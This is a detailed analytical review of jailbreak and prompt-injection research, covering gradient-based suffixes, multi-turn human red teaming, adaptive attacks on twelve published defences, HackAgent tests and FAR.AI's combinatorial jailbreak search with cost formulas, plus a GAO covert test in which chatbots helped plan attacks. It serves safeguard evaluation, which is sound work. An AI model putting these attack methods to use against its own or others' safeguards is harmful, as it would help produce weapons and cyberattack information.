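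The remaining possibility is that someone misused Fable and Anthropic missed it. Anyone who could get past its filters would probably be among the most skilled users, and so among the hardest to catch. Anthropic could help separate these explanations by publishing, for each model, how many people made harmful requests, how many the safeguards stopped, and how many of those then moved to a weaker model. A large number of blocked users on Fable would suggest that the safeguards were working, while a very small number would suggest that few people had tried.

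## Human attempts and automated attacks on the same defences

Threat reports show which methods some malicious users tried, but not whether another method would have worked better against the same safeguard. Researchers can test this by having people and programs attack the same target. In a 2024 comparison, experienced people did far better than every automated attack. A year later, programs that learned from the target's replies did about as well as a good individual contestant.

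### The gradient-based suffix

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, computed adversarial suffixes, the strings that Microsoft's red team later described as much rarer on forums than hand-written jailbreaks. A model that opens its reply by agreeing to a request usually goes on to fulfil it, so the researchers looked for a suffix that made such an opening more likely. They measured the loss as

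L(x) = −log p(y | x)

where x is the request with the suffix attached, y is the agreeing opening, and p is the probability that the model gives to y. The program used the gradient of L to shortlist replacement tokens, tested 512 candidates, kept the best one, and repeated the process 500 times. That makes 256,000 trials for a suffix of 20 tokens.

The researchers wanted one suffix to work on many requests. They computed it on 25 harmful requests and tested it on 100 new ones. It succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna, a small open-weight model, and 84% of the time on Meta's Llama 2. An attempt counted as a success if the model made a reasonable effort to comply, whether or not its answer was correct.

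They then sent suffixes computed on open-weight models to hosted models they couldn't see inside. Trying several suffixes in turn, they succeeded on 86.6% of 388 requests to GPT-3.5, 46.9% of those to GPT-4 and 2.1% of those to Claude 2. Vicuna's developers had trained it on ChatGPT's answers, which may explain why the suffixes transferred so well to OpenAI's models. Computing a suffix for longer sometimes made it transfer worse, because it became too closely fitted to the models it was computed on. Kaspersky's team may have had a similar problem with its stand-in detector in the 2021 malware contest.

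One of the researchers also took the requests that had failed on GPT-3.5 and reworded the readable part of each prompt, spending at most 30 seconds on each. Nearly all of them then worked. The computed suffix stayed in place, so this shows how much a little human rewording could add to an automated attack, not how well hand-written prompts work alone.

### Long conversations and single prompts

Over the next year, developers produced defences that stopped nearly all the known automated attacks. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han et al., 2024) tested four of these defences with experienced red teamers. Most of the researchers worked at Scale AI, which sells red teaming and so benefits from evidence that it works.

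All four defences protected the same small Llama 3 model. RR turns the model's output into gibberish when the model begins to produce harmful text. LAT trains the model to withstand disturbances to its internal workings, and DERTA trains it to refuse even after it has started to answer. The fourth, CYGNET, was a closed commercial system related to RR.

For each of 240 harmful requests, up to three people worked separately, with 30 minutes each to try to get an answer. They used an ordinary chat window, with no limit on the number of turns in a conversation. The researchers also ran six automated attacks, each limited to a single turn.

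| Attack | RR | LAT | DERTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, over several turns | 51.7% | 75.4% | 87.9% |
| Any of the six automated attacks | 8.3% | 10.0% | 68.3% |
| PAIR, which adapts without gradients | 5.4% | 5.8% | 29.6% |
| Gradient-based suffix | 2.9% | 2.9% | 35.0% |

People did better than all six programs combined, even though two of the programs had white-box access. The suffix attack beat PAIR only on DERTA, so access to gradients was not a big advantage. People got through CYGNET on 70.4% of requests. Its developers had reported a 0% success rate for every automated attack, although their set-up may have differed. CYGNET looked stronger than RR against automated attacks, but the red teamers found it easier to break. A developer who chose between the two on automated results alone might have picked the one that was weaker against people.

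The comparison doesn't show that human creativity caused the gap in success rates. The red teamers had several turns while the programs had one, and about 92% of the successful conversations used more than one turn. A program that could also hold a conversation might have closed much of the gap. The programs also ran with default settings, not adjusted to the defence, whereas the red teamers changed their approach as they went. One red teamer, for example, developed a new trick after finding that one that had worked well on CYGNET hardly ever worked on LAT.

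We can learn little about novices from these results, because most of the red teamers had tested at least three leading models before release. Even so, their average successful attack took between 12 and 18 minutes, depending on the defence. They had more trouble with a fifth defence, which tries to remove hazardous biology knowledge from the model. Few had any training in biology, so Li and colleagues dropped the 30-minute limit and stopped the experiment after a total of 240 hours. People still recovered more of the knowledge than the programs did, but succeeded less often than on the other defences. The researchers suspect that this kind of attack requires expertise in the subject, which is a separate skill from jailbreaking.

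### Twelve defences and four kinds of attack

The fullest comparison is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). The 14 researchers, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, objected that developers were testing defences with old collections of prompts or with standard programs running on small budgets. They attacked 12 published defences with methods adapted to each one.

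Only two of the 12 defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, are meant to stop jailbreaks. The others are meant to stop *prompt injection*, in which a third party hides instructions in material a model reads, such as an email, to make the model act against its user. The two problems have much in common, but a prompt injector usually wants one wrong action, such as a message sent to the wrong address, and doesn't need pages of reliable instructions.

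The researchers describe all their attacks as one repeated cycle. The attacker proposes some inputs, scores the results, selects the most promising inputs, and updates them for another round. They ran this cycle in four ways:

- In the gradient-based attack, they used the suffix method of Zou and colleagues, but only against RPO, because they consider current gradient methods unreliable for text.
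- In the *reinforcement learning* attack, a language model proposed inputs and the researchers adjusted its weights to favour inputs that scored well. It had five tries per session and 32 sessions for each case, and it could read how the defence worked in its developers' own paper.
- In the search attack, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote earlier attempts while another model scored their progress. The search could send up to 800 queries but usually stopped improving after 100 to 200.
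- In the human attack, more than 500 people entered an online contest with $20,000 in prizes and 40 challenges, all involving prompt injection.

The table gives the best automated result for ten of the defences. For the first three, the lower figure is the one the developers claimed; "nearly 0%" is Li and colleagues' summary of the claims for two of them. For the other seven, the researchers measured both figures on Gemini 2.5 Pro, using a fixed attack for the lower one.

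| Defence | What it does | Earlier or fixed attacks | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPO | Adds a protective prompt | Nearly 0% | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model | Nearly 0% | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model | 2% | 96% |
| Spotlighting | Marks trusted text | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | 21% | 95% |
| Protect AI | Filters text | 15% | 90% |
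| PromptGuard | Filters text | 26% | 94% |
| PIGuard | Filters text | 0% | 71% |
| Model Armor | Filters text | 28% | 90% |
| MELON | Runs the task twice and compares | 0% | 89% |

The remaining two defences did no better. The reinforcement learning attack succeeded against StruQ in every case tested. It also evaded Data Sentinel, whose developers had reported almost no missed attacks, and made the model do the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy.

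A fixed attack can also make an undefended model look safe. With no added defence, OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini resisted the fixed attack every time, but the search succeeded 75% of the time. GPT-5 Mini was still harder to attack than the other models. With Spotlighting added, the search succeeded 47% of the time, though the researchers expect a larger budget would raise that rate.

Some of the success rates in these tests are for attackers who had more information than the user of a hosted model would get. The search received the filters' confidence scores, much as contestants did in the 2021 phishing contest. Against RPO and Circuit Breakers, the reinforcement learning attack used the probabilities that the model gave to harmful text, which a chat window doesn't show. In the test of MELON on a Llama model, the search succeeded in 76% of cases without information about how the defence worked and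 in 95% with the details. Keeping the design secret would therefore have helped a little, but not enough to rely on.

### What the contest showed about people

Every challenge was beaten by at least one contestant, although the contestants weren't told which defences were in use. The search attack tried 29 of the same challenges and succeeded in 69% of them. On these figures alone, people clearly did better than the search attack.

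However, the 100% is the combined result of up to 500 people per scenario, while the search ran only once. Only three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. One automated run therefore did roughly as well as one contestant who tried every scenario. Nasr and colleagues think several independent runs would do much better, because the results varied a lot from run to run. A single malicious user is more like one contestant than the whole group, unless the user can copy jailbreaks that other people have published.

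Most submissions failed. Against one Gemini model protected by MELON, only 0.4% worked. As in the malware contests, that rate is a poor measure of how well the defence works, because many contestants were beginners and some may have sent the same input repeatedly.

The automated attacks also produced some misleading results. In a test of StruQ, the attacking model learned to earn a high score by repeating a phrase until the target echoed it, so the score did not measure the strength of the defence. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand to exclude such cases. They noticed no completely new strategy among the search's successes, only working combinations of known tricks, which are all that most attackers would need.

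### Templates, persuasion and search on Claude

The defences in those studies mostly protected small models or came from academic papers, but *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* compares several automated attacks on Anthropic's commercial models. Its author, Nicola Franco, heads the AI Security Lab at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence. The lab has no connection with Anthropic, but it develops HackAgent, the tool that carried out the attacks, so it has an interest in showing that the tool finds weaknesses.

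The original study, from June 2026, covered Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Franco later added Fable 5.1 and had five models from five companies judge every apparent success again. A jailbreak counted only if at least four of the five judged the reply harmful. The attacker, an open-weight model with its refusals removed, ran on local hardware and worked through 7,826 harmful requests.

| Attack | Adapts to replies? | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
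|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed templates | No | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |
| One-shot persuasion | No | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| PAIR | Yes | 7.66% | 4.70% | Not tested |
| Tree search | Yes | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

The fixed templates disguise a request, for example by encoding it or wrapping it in a standard role-play. In one-shot persuasion, the attacking model writes a new justification for each request but never sees the target's reply. Unlike PAIR, which works on a single prompt, tree search develops several versions at once and drops the weak ones. The PAIR tests covered only 38 of the 55 topics for Opus 4.8 and 27 for Fable 5.

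Franco concludes that adaptive attacks beat static ones decisively, but the figures support a weaker claim. Franco counts each of six templates as a separate attempt, but a whole tree search as one attempt, however many prompts it contained. If the 80 successful template attempts on Opus 4.8 all involved different requests, templates succeeded on about 1% of requests. Tree search would still be about eight times as successful, rather than the 50 times suggested by the percentages in the table.

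Some of the success of adaptive attacks may also not have depended on adaptation. About half of the successful tree searches on the two Fable models succeeded at the first of three steps, presumably before the attacker had seen any reply. On Fable 5.1, persuasion without feedback did nearly as well as the full search, although Franco used a newer attacking model for that round, which may have raised the success rates. Much of the advantage over templates seems to come from writing a plausible story for each request. Adapting to refusals adds more, especially against Fable 5, where tree search did about 12 times as well as persuasion.

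Fable 5 did well partly because it often returned nothing. It replied to 56% of the persuasion and tree-search attempts, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8. Among attempts that drew a reply, tree search succeeded 9.7% of the time on Fable 5 and 10.1% on Opus 4.8. Franco treats this similarity as a reason to doubt that Fable 5 is harder to break. But an attacker gets no help from an attempt that returns nothing, so the lower overall rate is more relevant to a test of misuse.

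Adaptive attacks also differed in which subjects they were most successful on. On Opus 4.8, PAIR succeeded on 18.5% of cybersecurity requests and tree search on 11.4%, but on criminal and economic requests tree search succeeded on 11.5% and PAIR on 4.8%. A tester who ran only one of them would have misjudged which subjects were best protected.

Franco calls the models "reliably breakable", which seems too strong if an attacker has one particular goal, since even the best attack failed on more than nine requests in ten. The study didn't test whether any one jailbreak worked across a whole domain, or whether the harmful answers were correct. It also left out the filters and account monitoring that a company may add to its own product. However, the judges saw only the replies that HackAgent had already flagged, so any successes it missed were not counted.

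### Adaptation and gradients

Two of these studies tested the same defence, since RR is the technique behind Circuit Breakers. Both used harmful requests from the same public collection. Li and colleagues succeeded 2.9% of the time with the gradient-based suffix and 51.7% with human attackers, while Nasr and colleagues reached 100% with reinforcement learning. The suffix program calculated gradients through the target model but ran with standard settings. The reinforcement learning attack didn't use those gradients, but it was given information about the defence and kept adjusting to it. This suggests that adaptation may matter more than gradients. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the two attacks also had different budgets and the teams may have used different versions of the model.

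Nasr and colleagues tried a gradient-based attack beside another method on only one defence, RPO. The gradient-based attack succeeded 96% of the time and reinforcement learning 98%, so an attacker without gradients would have lost nothing there. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) reports that automated search without gradients has also broken strong classifiers, including ones that Anthropic and OpenAI use.

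Researchers expected more from gradients partly because, with image classifiers, gradient-based programs needed little computation and broke defences far more effectively than any person could. Language models are harder to attack this way, since changing one word can alter their behaviour unpredictably. Nasr and colleagues therefore think that testing language models is more like ordinary computer security, where experts write attacks for each target and use programs to help.

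Human testers and automated attacks tend to miss different things. According to *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025), human testers often miss unnatural-looking inputs that white-box attacks discover, while automated attacks don't naturally include some strategies that people think of, such as spreading a request over several turns. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) compares manual and automated attempts at the same set of challenges. Automated attempts had a higher success rate on most of them, particularly those that rewarded systematic exploration, but manual attempts sometimes did better on challenges that required a new idea. People who can write attack programs may also be more skilled in general, which would make automation look more effective than it is.

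A program can also build on attacks that people have invented. *AutoRedTeamer* (2025) describes a system that succeeded 75% of the time with attacks designed by people, 78% with attacks it had proposed itself, and either 82% or 86% with both (the paper gives conflicting figures). This modest gain is a reason to give automated testers the jailbreaks that people have already found.

Jailbreaks that people invent also become less effective once developers know about them. People came up with splitting a harmful request into parts, a method that automated attacks hadn't discovered, but it was one of the fixed templates that almost never worked on Opus 4.8 or Fable 5. A test that relies on old human jailbreaks may therefore miss what people would try next.

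### Whether attackers will move on to stronger methods

Nasr and colleagues want developers to test against an attacker who knows the defence and has plenty of computing power. Security researchers have long made this assumption, partly because a defender can't choose the attacker. Few of the malicious users in threat reports match that description, so the case for testing against such an attacker depends largely on what attackers will do later. If they use simple methods because those work, they will have a reason to try better ones once safeguards block them.

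Some simple methods have already stopped working. An attacker whose templates fail on Fable 5 doesn't need to learn about gradients to do better. HackAgent is free, and its attacking model ran without a human expert writing the prompts. Once an expert has designed such a program, people with much less skill can run it, as happened with the Cylance bypass. Developers also can't safely wait for stronger attacks to show up in their records, because skilled users are probably the hardest to catch.

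Anthropic's threat report contains some evidence of escalation. The espionage group automated the rebuilding of its malware, and the Chinese lab scaled up its best techniques for extracting Claude's reasoning. Both were organisations with staff, money and a lasting reason to continue. No comparable case shows a lone novice moving from pasted prompts to automated search.

People who prefer to test against observed attackers can reply that stronger attacks require more resources and attract attention, and that attackers have an easier option. The first point is convincing for gradient-based attacks, but much less so for automated search. In the tests by Nasr and colleagues, when the search succeeded at all, it typically needed between 13 and 110 queries to find its first success.

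A better objection is that a provider could detect an account that sends dozens of harmful requests. Li and colleagues didn't limit how many queries their red teamers could send in the allotted time, and Franco didn't model monitoring, so both studies probably overstate what an attacker with only one account could do.

An attacker can also switch to another model, as Zhipu's employees and the virology platform's developer did. In both cases, the user responded to a stronger safeguard by leaving rather than by attacking it harder. Switching works only while the other model is good enough for the task. If only the protected model can do what an attacker wants, a determined attacker has more reason to put effort into breaking its safeguards. The argument for testing against stronger attackers is therefore most persuasive for the most capable models, even if nobody has yet caught such an attacker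 using one.

The standard that Nasr and colleagues propose doesn't distinguish between the 12 defences, since all of them failed it. They say they were not trying to measure how hard each defence was to break, but a developer choosing between imperfect defences needs that information. They also accept that filters can be useful against unsophisticated attackers, though some filters interfered with ordinary work. Protect AI's filter, for example, cut the share of legitimate tasks that Gemini completed from 74% to 39%. To compare defences, a developer could run the same adaptive attack with limits of 10, 100 and 800 queries and report the success rate at each. A defence that failed only at 800 would still be useful against someone whose account the provider would close after 20 queries.

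## Two 2026 tests that used publicly known techniques

Malicious users can copy jailbreaks from research papers and forums instead of inventing their own. In 2026 two organisations tested how well such public techniques work. FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, sent 1,500 prepared attacks to the leading models of four companies. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports that two of the models withstood all of them. Investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, covertly questioned chatbots from the same four companies. They got past the safeguards of all four, according to GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026).

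### An attacker with 67 building blocks

FAR.AI published its results in July together with a "Minimal Standard for Safeguards". To meet it, a model must not reliably give usable help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, or with cyberattacks, when someone uses a known or easily found version of certain jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues deliberately set a low bar, so a model that meets the standard may still be insecure. A model that fails is open to attacks that other developers already stop with published methods, and its developer can hardly say the attacks were hard to foresee, since a cheap program can find them.

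The attacker in this test combines 67 building blocks. Twenty-three are main strategies, which place the harmful request inside a story, a document or some other frame. Twenty-one are additions that make a refusal less likely, such as a false claim of authority. Seventeen are transformations, such as translation or encoding, and six are follow-up messages. Most of these come from research papers, public code, forums and chat servers, and the team invented a few. It adapted most of the borrowed ones because it expected providers to have blocked the exact wording of widely shared prompts. Most of the actual prompts were therefore not public, even though the techniques were, and a novice who pasted in the originals would probably do worse.

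Each attack consists of one main strategy, any number of additions, at most one transformation and sometimes a follow-up, which allows more than 100 million combinations. The attacks are all static, meaning that their wording, including any follow-up, doesn't change with the model's replies. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks, the kind that broke all 12 defences in Nasr and colleagues' study, because searching against a live model for every attack and request would have cost too much. They intend to cover adaptive attacks in later versions of the standard.

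FAR.AI's attacker still learns something from the model through a crude search, in which it tries many fixed attacks and keeps the ones that work. But it can't use one refusal to improve the next attempt, the way a person rewriting a prompt can.

A program assembled 1,000 of the 1,500 attacks by choosing additions, transformations and follow-ups at random. One experienced red-teamer specified the other 500, using building blocks that had worked well in the past and leaving out those likely to fail, but did not tailor the attacks to any particular model. Both sets covered the 23 main strategies about equally, so the red-teamer's experience affected only what was combined with each strategy.

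The team tested Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 through the companies' programming interfaces, along with three earlier models. It ran all the tests in the weeks beginning 29 June and 13 July.

### What counted as a universal jailbreak

Timm and colleagues wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 for each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half are plainly harmful. The other half, which outside experts reviewed, state no harmful intent but ask for technical information with few legitimate uses. The team called an attack universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the requests (54 of 72) in at least one domain.

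Trying every attack on every request would have taken 540,000 attempts per model, so the team screened the attacks in three stages. It first tried each attack on eight requests per domain and kept those that succeeded on at least four. It then tried the remaining attacks on 24 new requests, kept those that succeeded on at least half, and tried only these on all 72. The first stage took 60,000 attempts per model and would seldom have eliminated a good attack. An attack that works on 75% of requests has about a 97% chance of succeeding on at least four out of eight, if the results are independent.

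Three automated graders, all using the model GPT-5.4 Mini, scored every reply on how far it complied, whether it addressed the request, and how much of a list of harmful details it contained. A reply had to pass all three to count as a success. Members of FAR.AI's red team then labelled 600 replies by hand, and the graders' results matched their labels on 89%. The graders wrongly passed 2.3% of the replies that people labelled failures and missed 23.6% of those that people labelled successes. These figures slightly overstate the graders' accuracy, because the team rechecked only the replies where the human and automated results differed. Before the recheck, the results matched on 86%.

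Missing nearly a quarter of successes has a large effect when the threshold is 75%. At these average error rates, a jailbreak that actually worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and fall below the threshold. In biology, where the graders missed a third of the successes, even a jailbreak that worked every time would score about 67%. The errors can't be this evenly spread, since the earlier model Grok 4.3 had ten universal jailbreaks in biology. Still, the published counts are more likely to be too low than too high.

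The graders' mistakes are less of a worry for the models that withstood the attacks. People read 200 replies from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, rechecked the doubtful ones, and found no successful attacks. Both models are older than those in the final comparison, so this is only indirect support.

The graders checked for detail and relevance but not for accuracy. Timm and colleagues cite Zhu and colleagues for the view that jailbreaking stops reducing accuracy as models become more capable. This overstates the finding, because even the strongest model in that study lost 7.7% on average. The lists of harmful details came from answers by a jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model that anyone can download. Someone who jailbreaks Grok may therefore learn little that they couldn't have learned from DeepSeek, and the test can't measure how much more Grok adds.

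### What experience added

The team also sent each request ten times without any jailbreak, to imitate someone who simply keeps asking. The results therefore cover three attackers:

| Attacker | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats each of 360 plain requests ten times | 15 requests answered | 1 answered | 0 | 1 answered |
| Combines techniques at random, 1,000 attacks | 63 universal jailbreaks (6.3%) | 18 (1.8%) | 0 | 0 |
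| Combines techniques from experience, 500 attacks | 385 (77%) | 231 (46%) | 0 | 0 |

Timm and colleagues say that search guided by an expert red-teamer found roughly ten times as many universal jailbreaks as random search. But the expert's set of attacks was only half as large, so the hit rates give a better comparison. The expert's hit rate was about 12 times the random rate on Grok 4.5 and 26 times on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Someone choosing attacks at random would try about 16 on average before finding a universal one on Grok, and about 56 on Gemini. The expert would need one or two on Grok and two or three on Gemini.

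Much of this experience would fit on a short list. The red-teamer relied heavily on a few building blocks that made success more likely and avoided others that had no effect or made it less likely. The team identified the same blocks from the random search by comparing attacks that contained each block with attacks that didn't. The red-teamer's attacks and the random ones also did best in the same domains. An attacker without experience could therefore run the random search, see what worked, and then choose blocks almost as well, or could find the list on a forum. Testers who model this knowledge as a rare skill would underestimate novices who can copy it.

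The random attacker is not a typical novice either. It has no judgement, but it has building blocks adapted by professionals, software to combine them and graders to identify successful attacks. Only one red-teamer chose the expert attacks, so it is hard to say how much better or worse another would have done.

Many different strategies succeeded against the two weaker models. The 500 attacks were divided about equally among 23 main strategies, or about 22 attacks each, so the 385 successes on Grok 4.5 must have involved at least 18 strategies, and the 231 on Gemini at least 11. Blocking one strategy would have left most of the others usable.

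Biology was the exception, since random search found no universal jailbreak there on any of the four models. Filtering is probably why, because when the team sent the biology requests without a jailbreak, the companies' systems blocked at least 80% of them before the model wrote anything. Google's and SpaceXAI's systems blocked none of the cyber or explosives requests in this way. OpenAI's system let most chemical, nuclear and explosives requests through to the model, but no attack on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in those domains, so it must have had other protections. These results support Timm and colleagues' main recommendation to combine input and output filters with monitoring of the model's reasoning and internal signals.

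Experience made no measurable difference for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, because the red-teamer's success rate was also zero. Their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, had no universal jailbreaks either. This is compatible with Franco's HackAgent tests, where adaptive attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded on about one request in 12, because an attack can succeed on some requests and still fall far short of 75% of a domain.

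### The price of a jailbreak

Timm and colleagues estimate that finding a universal jailbreak by random search costs an average of about $58 on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. These averages are the total spent divided by the number of jailbreaks found, so the whole search cost about $3,650 on Grok (63 jailbreaks × $58) and about $5,000 on Gemini (18 jailbreaks × $278).

The average isn't quite what an attacker would pay. Most attackers need only one jailbreak, and several of those found may be minor variations on the same idea. The team therefore made a second estimate for an attacker who tests candidates one at a time and stops at the first that is reliable. The attacker tries each candidate on eight requests and drops it if it fails on more than half. The survivors go through a longer test of 103 requests. That number comes from two requirements: the attacker should wrongly accept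 a candidate that works only 75% of the time in no more than 5% of cases, and should recognise one that works 85% of the time in at least 80% of cases. The expected cost is then

cost = c × [8 + s(103 − 8)] × (N / W) × R

Here c is the average price of one attempt, s is the average chance that a candidate passes the short test, and N is the number of candidates. W is the sum of the candidates' chances of passing both tests, so N / W is roughly how many candidates the attacker must go through to find one that passes both. R corrects for near-copies. It equals 1 if the successful candidates share no building blocks and rises as they share more.

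As an invented example, suppose 10% of candidates pass the short test. Each candidate then needs 17.5 attempts on average. If W is 40 for a pool of 1,000, the attacker goes through 25 candidates, or about 440 attempts, which cost $88 at 20 cents each. If the successes overlap enough that R is 2, the cost doubles to about $175.

The team's estimates by domain are as follows:

| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
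|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 |
| Biological | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |

An attacker who skipped the short test and tried every candidate on 103 requests would pay about five to eleven times as much in the first four domains, so the cost depends on how sensibly the attacker spends as well as on the safeguards.

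The models ranked in the same order whenever the team changed its assumptions, but the estimated dollar costs changed. The estimated cost falls as the threshold for a universal jailbreak rises, partly because confirming a higher success rate takes fewer attempts. A jailbreak that works on 90% of requests should be harder to find than one that works on 60%, so the dollar figures are a poor measure of absolute difficulty.

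The estimates also cover only what the provider charges for the attempts. They leave out the work of building the toolkit and the effect of account bans. For an attacker who has to build the toolkit, the first jailbreak would cost far more than $58.

### What finding no jailbreak can tell us

For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, W is close to zero and the formula gives an infinite cost. Timm and colleagues replace W with 3, using a statistical rule for searches that find nothing. If a share p of all candidates worked, the chance of drawing n candidates and finding none that works would be

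(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

This chance is 5% when np is about 3, which means p is 0.3% for 1,000 random attacks. The search therefore makes it unlikely that more than about three attacks in 1,000 work, but it is only weak evidence against smaller shares. If one in 1,000 worked, a search of this size would still find none 37% of the time. There are over 100 million possible combinations, so even 0.3% would be about 300,000 working jailbreaks.

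Putting 3 into the formula gives the lower bound of $14,200. Timm and colleagues say they are 95% confident that an attacker would have to spend at least this much if a jailbreak exists, but any single attacker might get lucky on the first try and spend less. The bound is on the average cost of searching this pool at random, so it doesn't apply to someone who uses another technique or adapts to the model's replies. The UK AI Security Institute's experts found universal jailbreaks in every system they had tested by December 2025, sometimes after many hours of work on a new attack.

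The bound is the same $14,200 for both models in every domain, and for biology on Grok and Gemini, so it can't show which of these safeguards is strongest. A larger search that also found nothing would have produced a higher bound for the same models. The expert's 500 failures add useful evidence, because the same attacks usually worked on Grok and often worked on Gemini.

### Four chatbots questioned in secret

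GAO tested ordinary chatbots in the spring of 2026 at the request of Senator Maggie Hassan. Its report is dated 16 October and was publicly released on 18 November, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026). The investigators chose the four most used chatbots: Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini. They randomly assigned two to a scenario about a bombing meant to cause mass casualties, and two to a scenario about an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. They don't say which chatbot produced which result.

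According to Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours*, the investigators posed as ordinary users. All four chatbots' safeguards reacted at some point, for instance by refusing a request, removing information or suspending an account. Each time, the investigators got around them with what GAO calls common techniques, and each chatbot produced information for an attack in less than 12 hours. The prompts and exact methods remain secret. GAO cautions that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience, so 12 hours is not an estimate of what a novice would need.

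The investigators had to be persistent. In FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's audits of information technology, describes discussing more than 300 prompts with one company. The company said that about a third had received harmless answers and another third refusals, while others had led the model to suggest something less harmful. Walsh replied that the safeguards had still failed because the investigators got what they wanted.

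That company was probably OpenAI, which reviewed 325 responses, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026). FedScoop reports that OpenAI judged that three responses fell short of its policies. If those three were among the 325, fewer than 1% of the responses fell short. A success rate per prompt would make ChatGPT look very safe, while GAO counted the whole session as a failure of ChatGPT's safeguards. Both descriptions may be accurate, but GAO's is closer to what a malicious user cares about.

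### Whether the plans would have worked

GAO did more than FAR.AI to check the answers. Its investigators did their own research, visited sites and consulted experts, and concluded that the plans were largely viable. They did not try to establish whether a real attack would succeed, and they left some instructions untested for safety. AP's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026) reports that site visits revealed mistakes, including misplaced roads on a map.

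Walsh told Cybernews that the two bombing plans contained no such invented details. But IBTimes UK reported that a proposed date didn't match any scheduled event, and only the bombing plans gave exact dates, so the two accounts are hard to reconcile. The error wouldn't necessarily have made the plan less dangerous.

It is also unclear how much of each plan came from the chatbot. MeriTalk reports that the investigators combined the chatbot's replies with outside sources and their own experience. OpenAI complained that the report didn't consistently separate ChatGPT's contributions from the rest. GAO cited its description of its methods and maintained that ChatGPT had in the end supplied information someone could use in an attack.

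The test did not measure uplift. Anthropic objected that the investigators had not tried the same tasks without a chatbot, so they couldn't say how much the AI had helped. GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful, but said measuring any gain in speed over a web search was outside the study's scope. Cybernews writes that the chatbots did in hours what would normally take weeks or months, but GAO had no measurement to support that. A bomb plan from a chatbot may be viable and still contain only information that a patient person could have found in a library. To find out, GAO would have needed a second group of investigators to work on the same scenarios with only a search engine.

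### How the companies replied

None of the four companies claimed that its safeguards had worked perfectly. Anthropic did not dispute that a determined tester can get harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request, but said it couldn't verify the findings. It asked for more detail so that it could reproduce the results and improve its safeguards, according to Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*. Anthropic also objected to comparing chatbots that had faced different scenarios. GAO agreed that the tests didn't support such comparisons and involved too few trials for statistical significance.

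Google pointed out that the tests had used earlier models and that it was still improving its safeguards. SpaceXAI said it had strengthened several layers of protection since the spring. It also said that GAO's paid American accounts were lower-risk than free or foreign ones, and that its moderation takes this into account. That may explain part of Grok's result, but it is a weak defence, because a malicious person in the United States can also buy a subscription and would then face the same lighter moderation.

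OpenAI sent the requests behind the 325 responses to its newer model, GPT-6 Astra. It reported more refusals and safer alternatives overall, and said that Astra refused the requests behind the three bad responses. Nobody outside the company has checked this. Even if OpenAI's report is correct, replaying the old requests turns an adaptive attack into a static one, because the investigators chose their words in response to an older model's replies. If Astra had refused, they would presumably have tried different wording.

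The slower safeguards did little in these tests. IBTimes UK reports that one company suspended an investigator's account only after the testing had ended. Two other companies removed parts of the chat history, though the auditors couldn't tell whether this was a safety measure or a fault. By then, the investigators already had the information. Late detection could still help against a real attacker, who would need time to prepare, but only if the company or the police acted on it.

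### Why the results differ

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak on the Claude and GPT models it tested, while GAO got past the safeguards of both Claude and ChatGPT. Both tests used publicly known techniques on systems from the same companies, but they had little else in common.

| | Timm and colleagues | GAO |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 | Consumer versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok |
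| Time of tests | June and July 2026 | Spring 2026 |
| Topics | Five weapons and cyber domains | A bombing or an attack on the grid |
| After a refusal | The attack stays the same | The investigator tries again |
| Success | One attack works on 75% of a domain's requests | One session yields enough for a viable plan |
| Checks on the answers | Detail and relevance | Research, site visits and experts |

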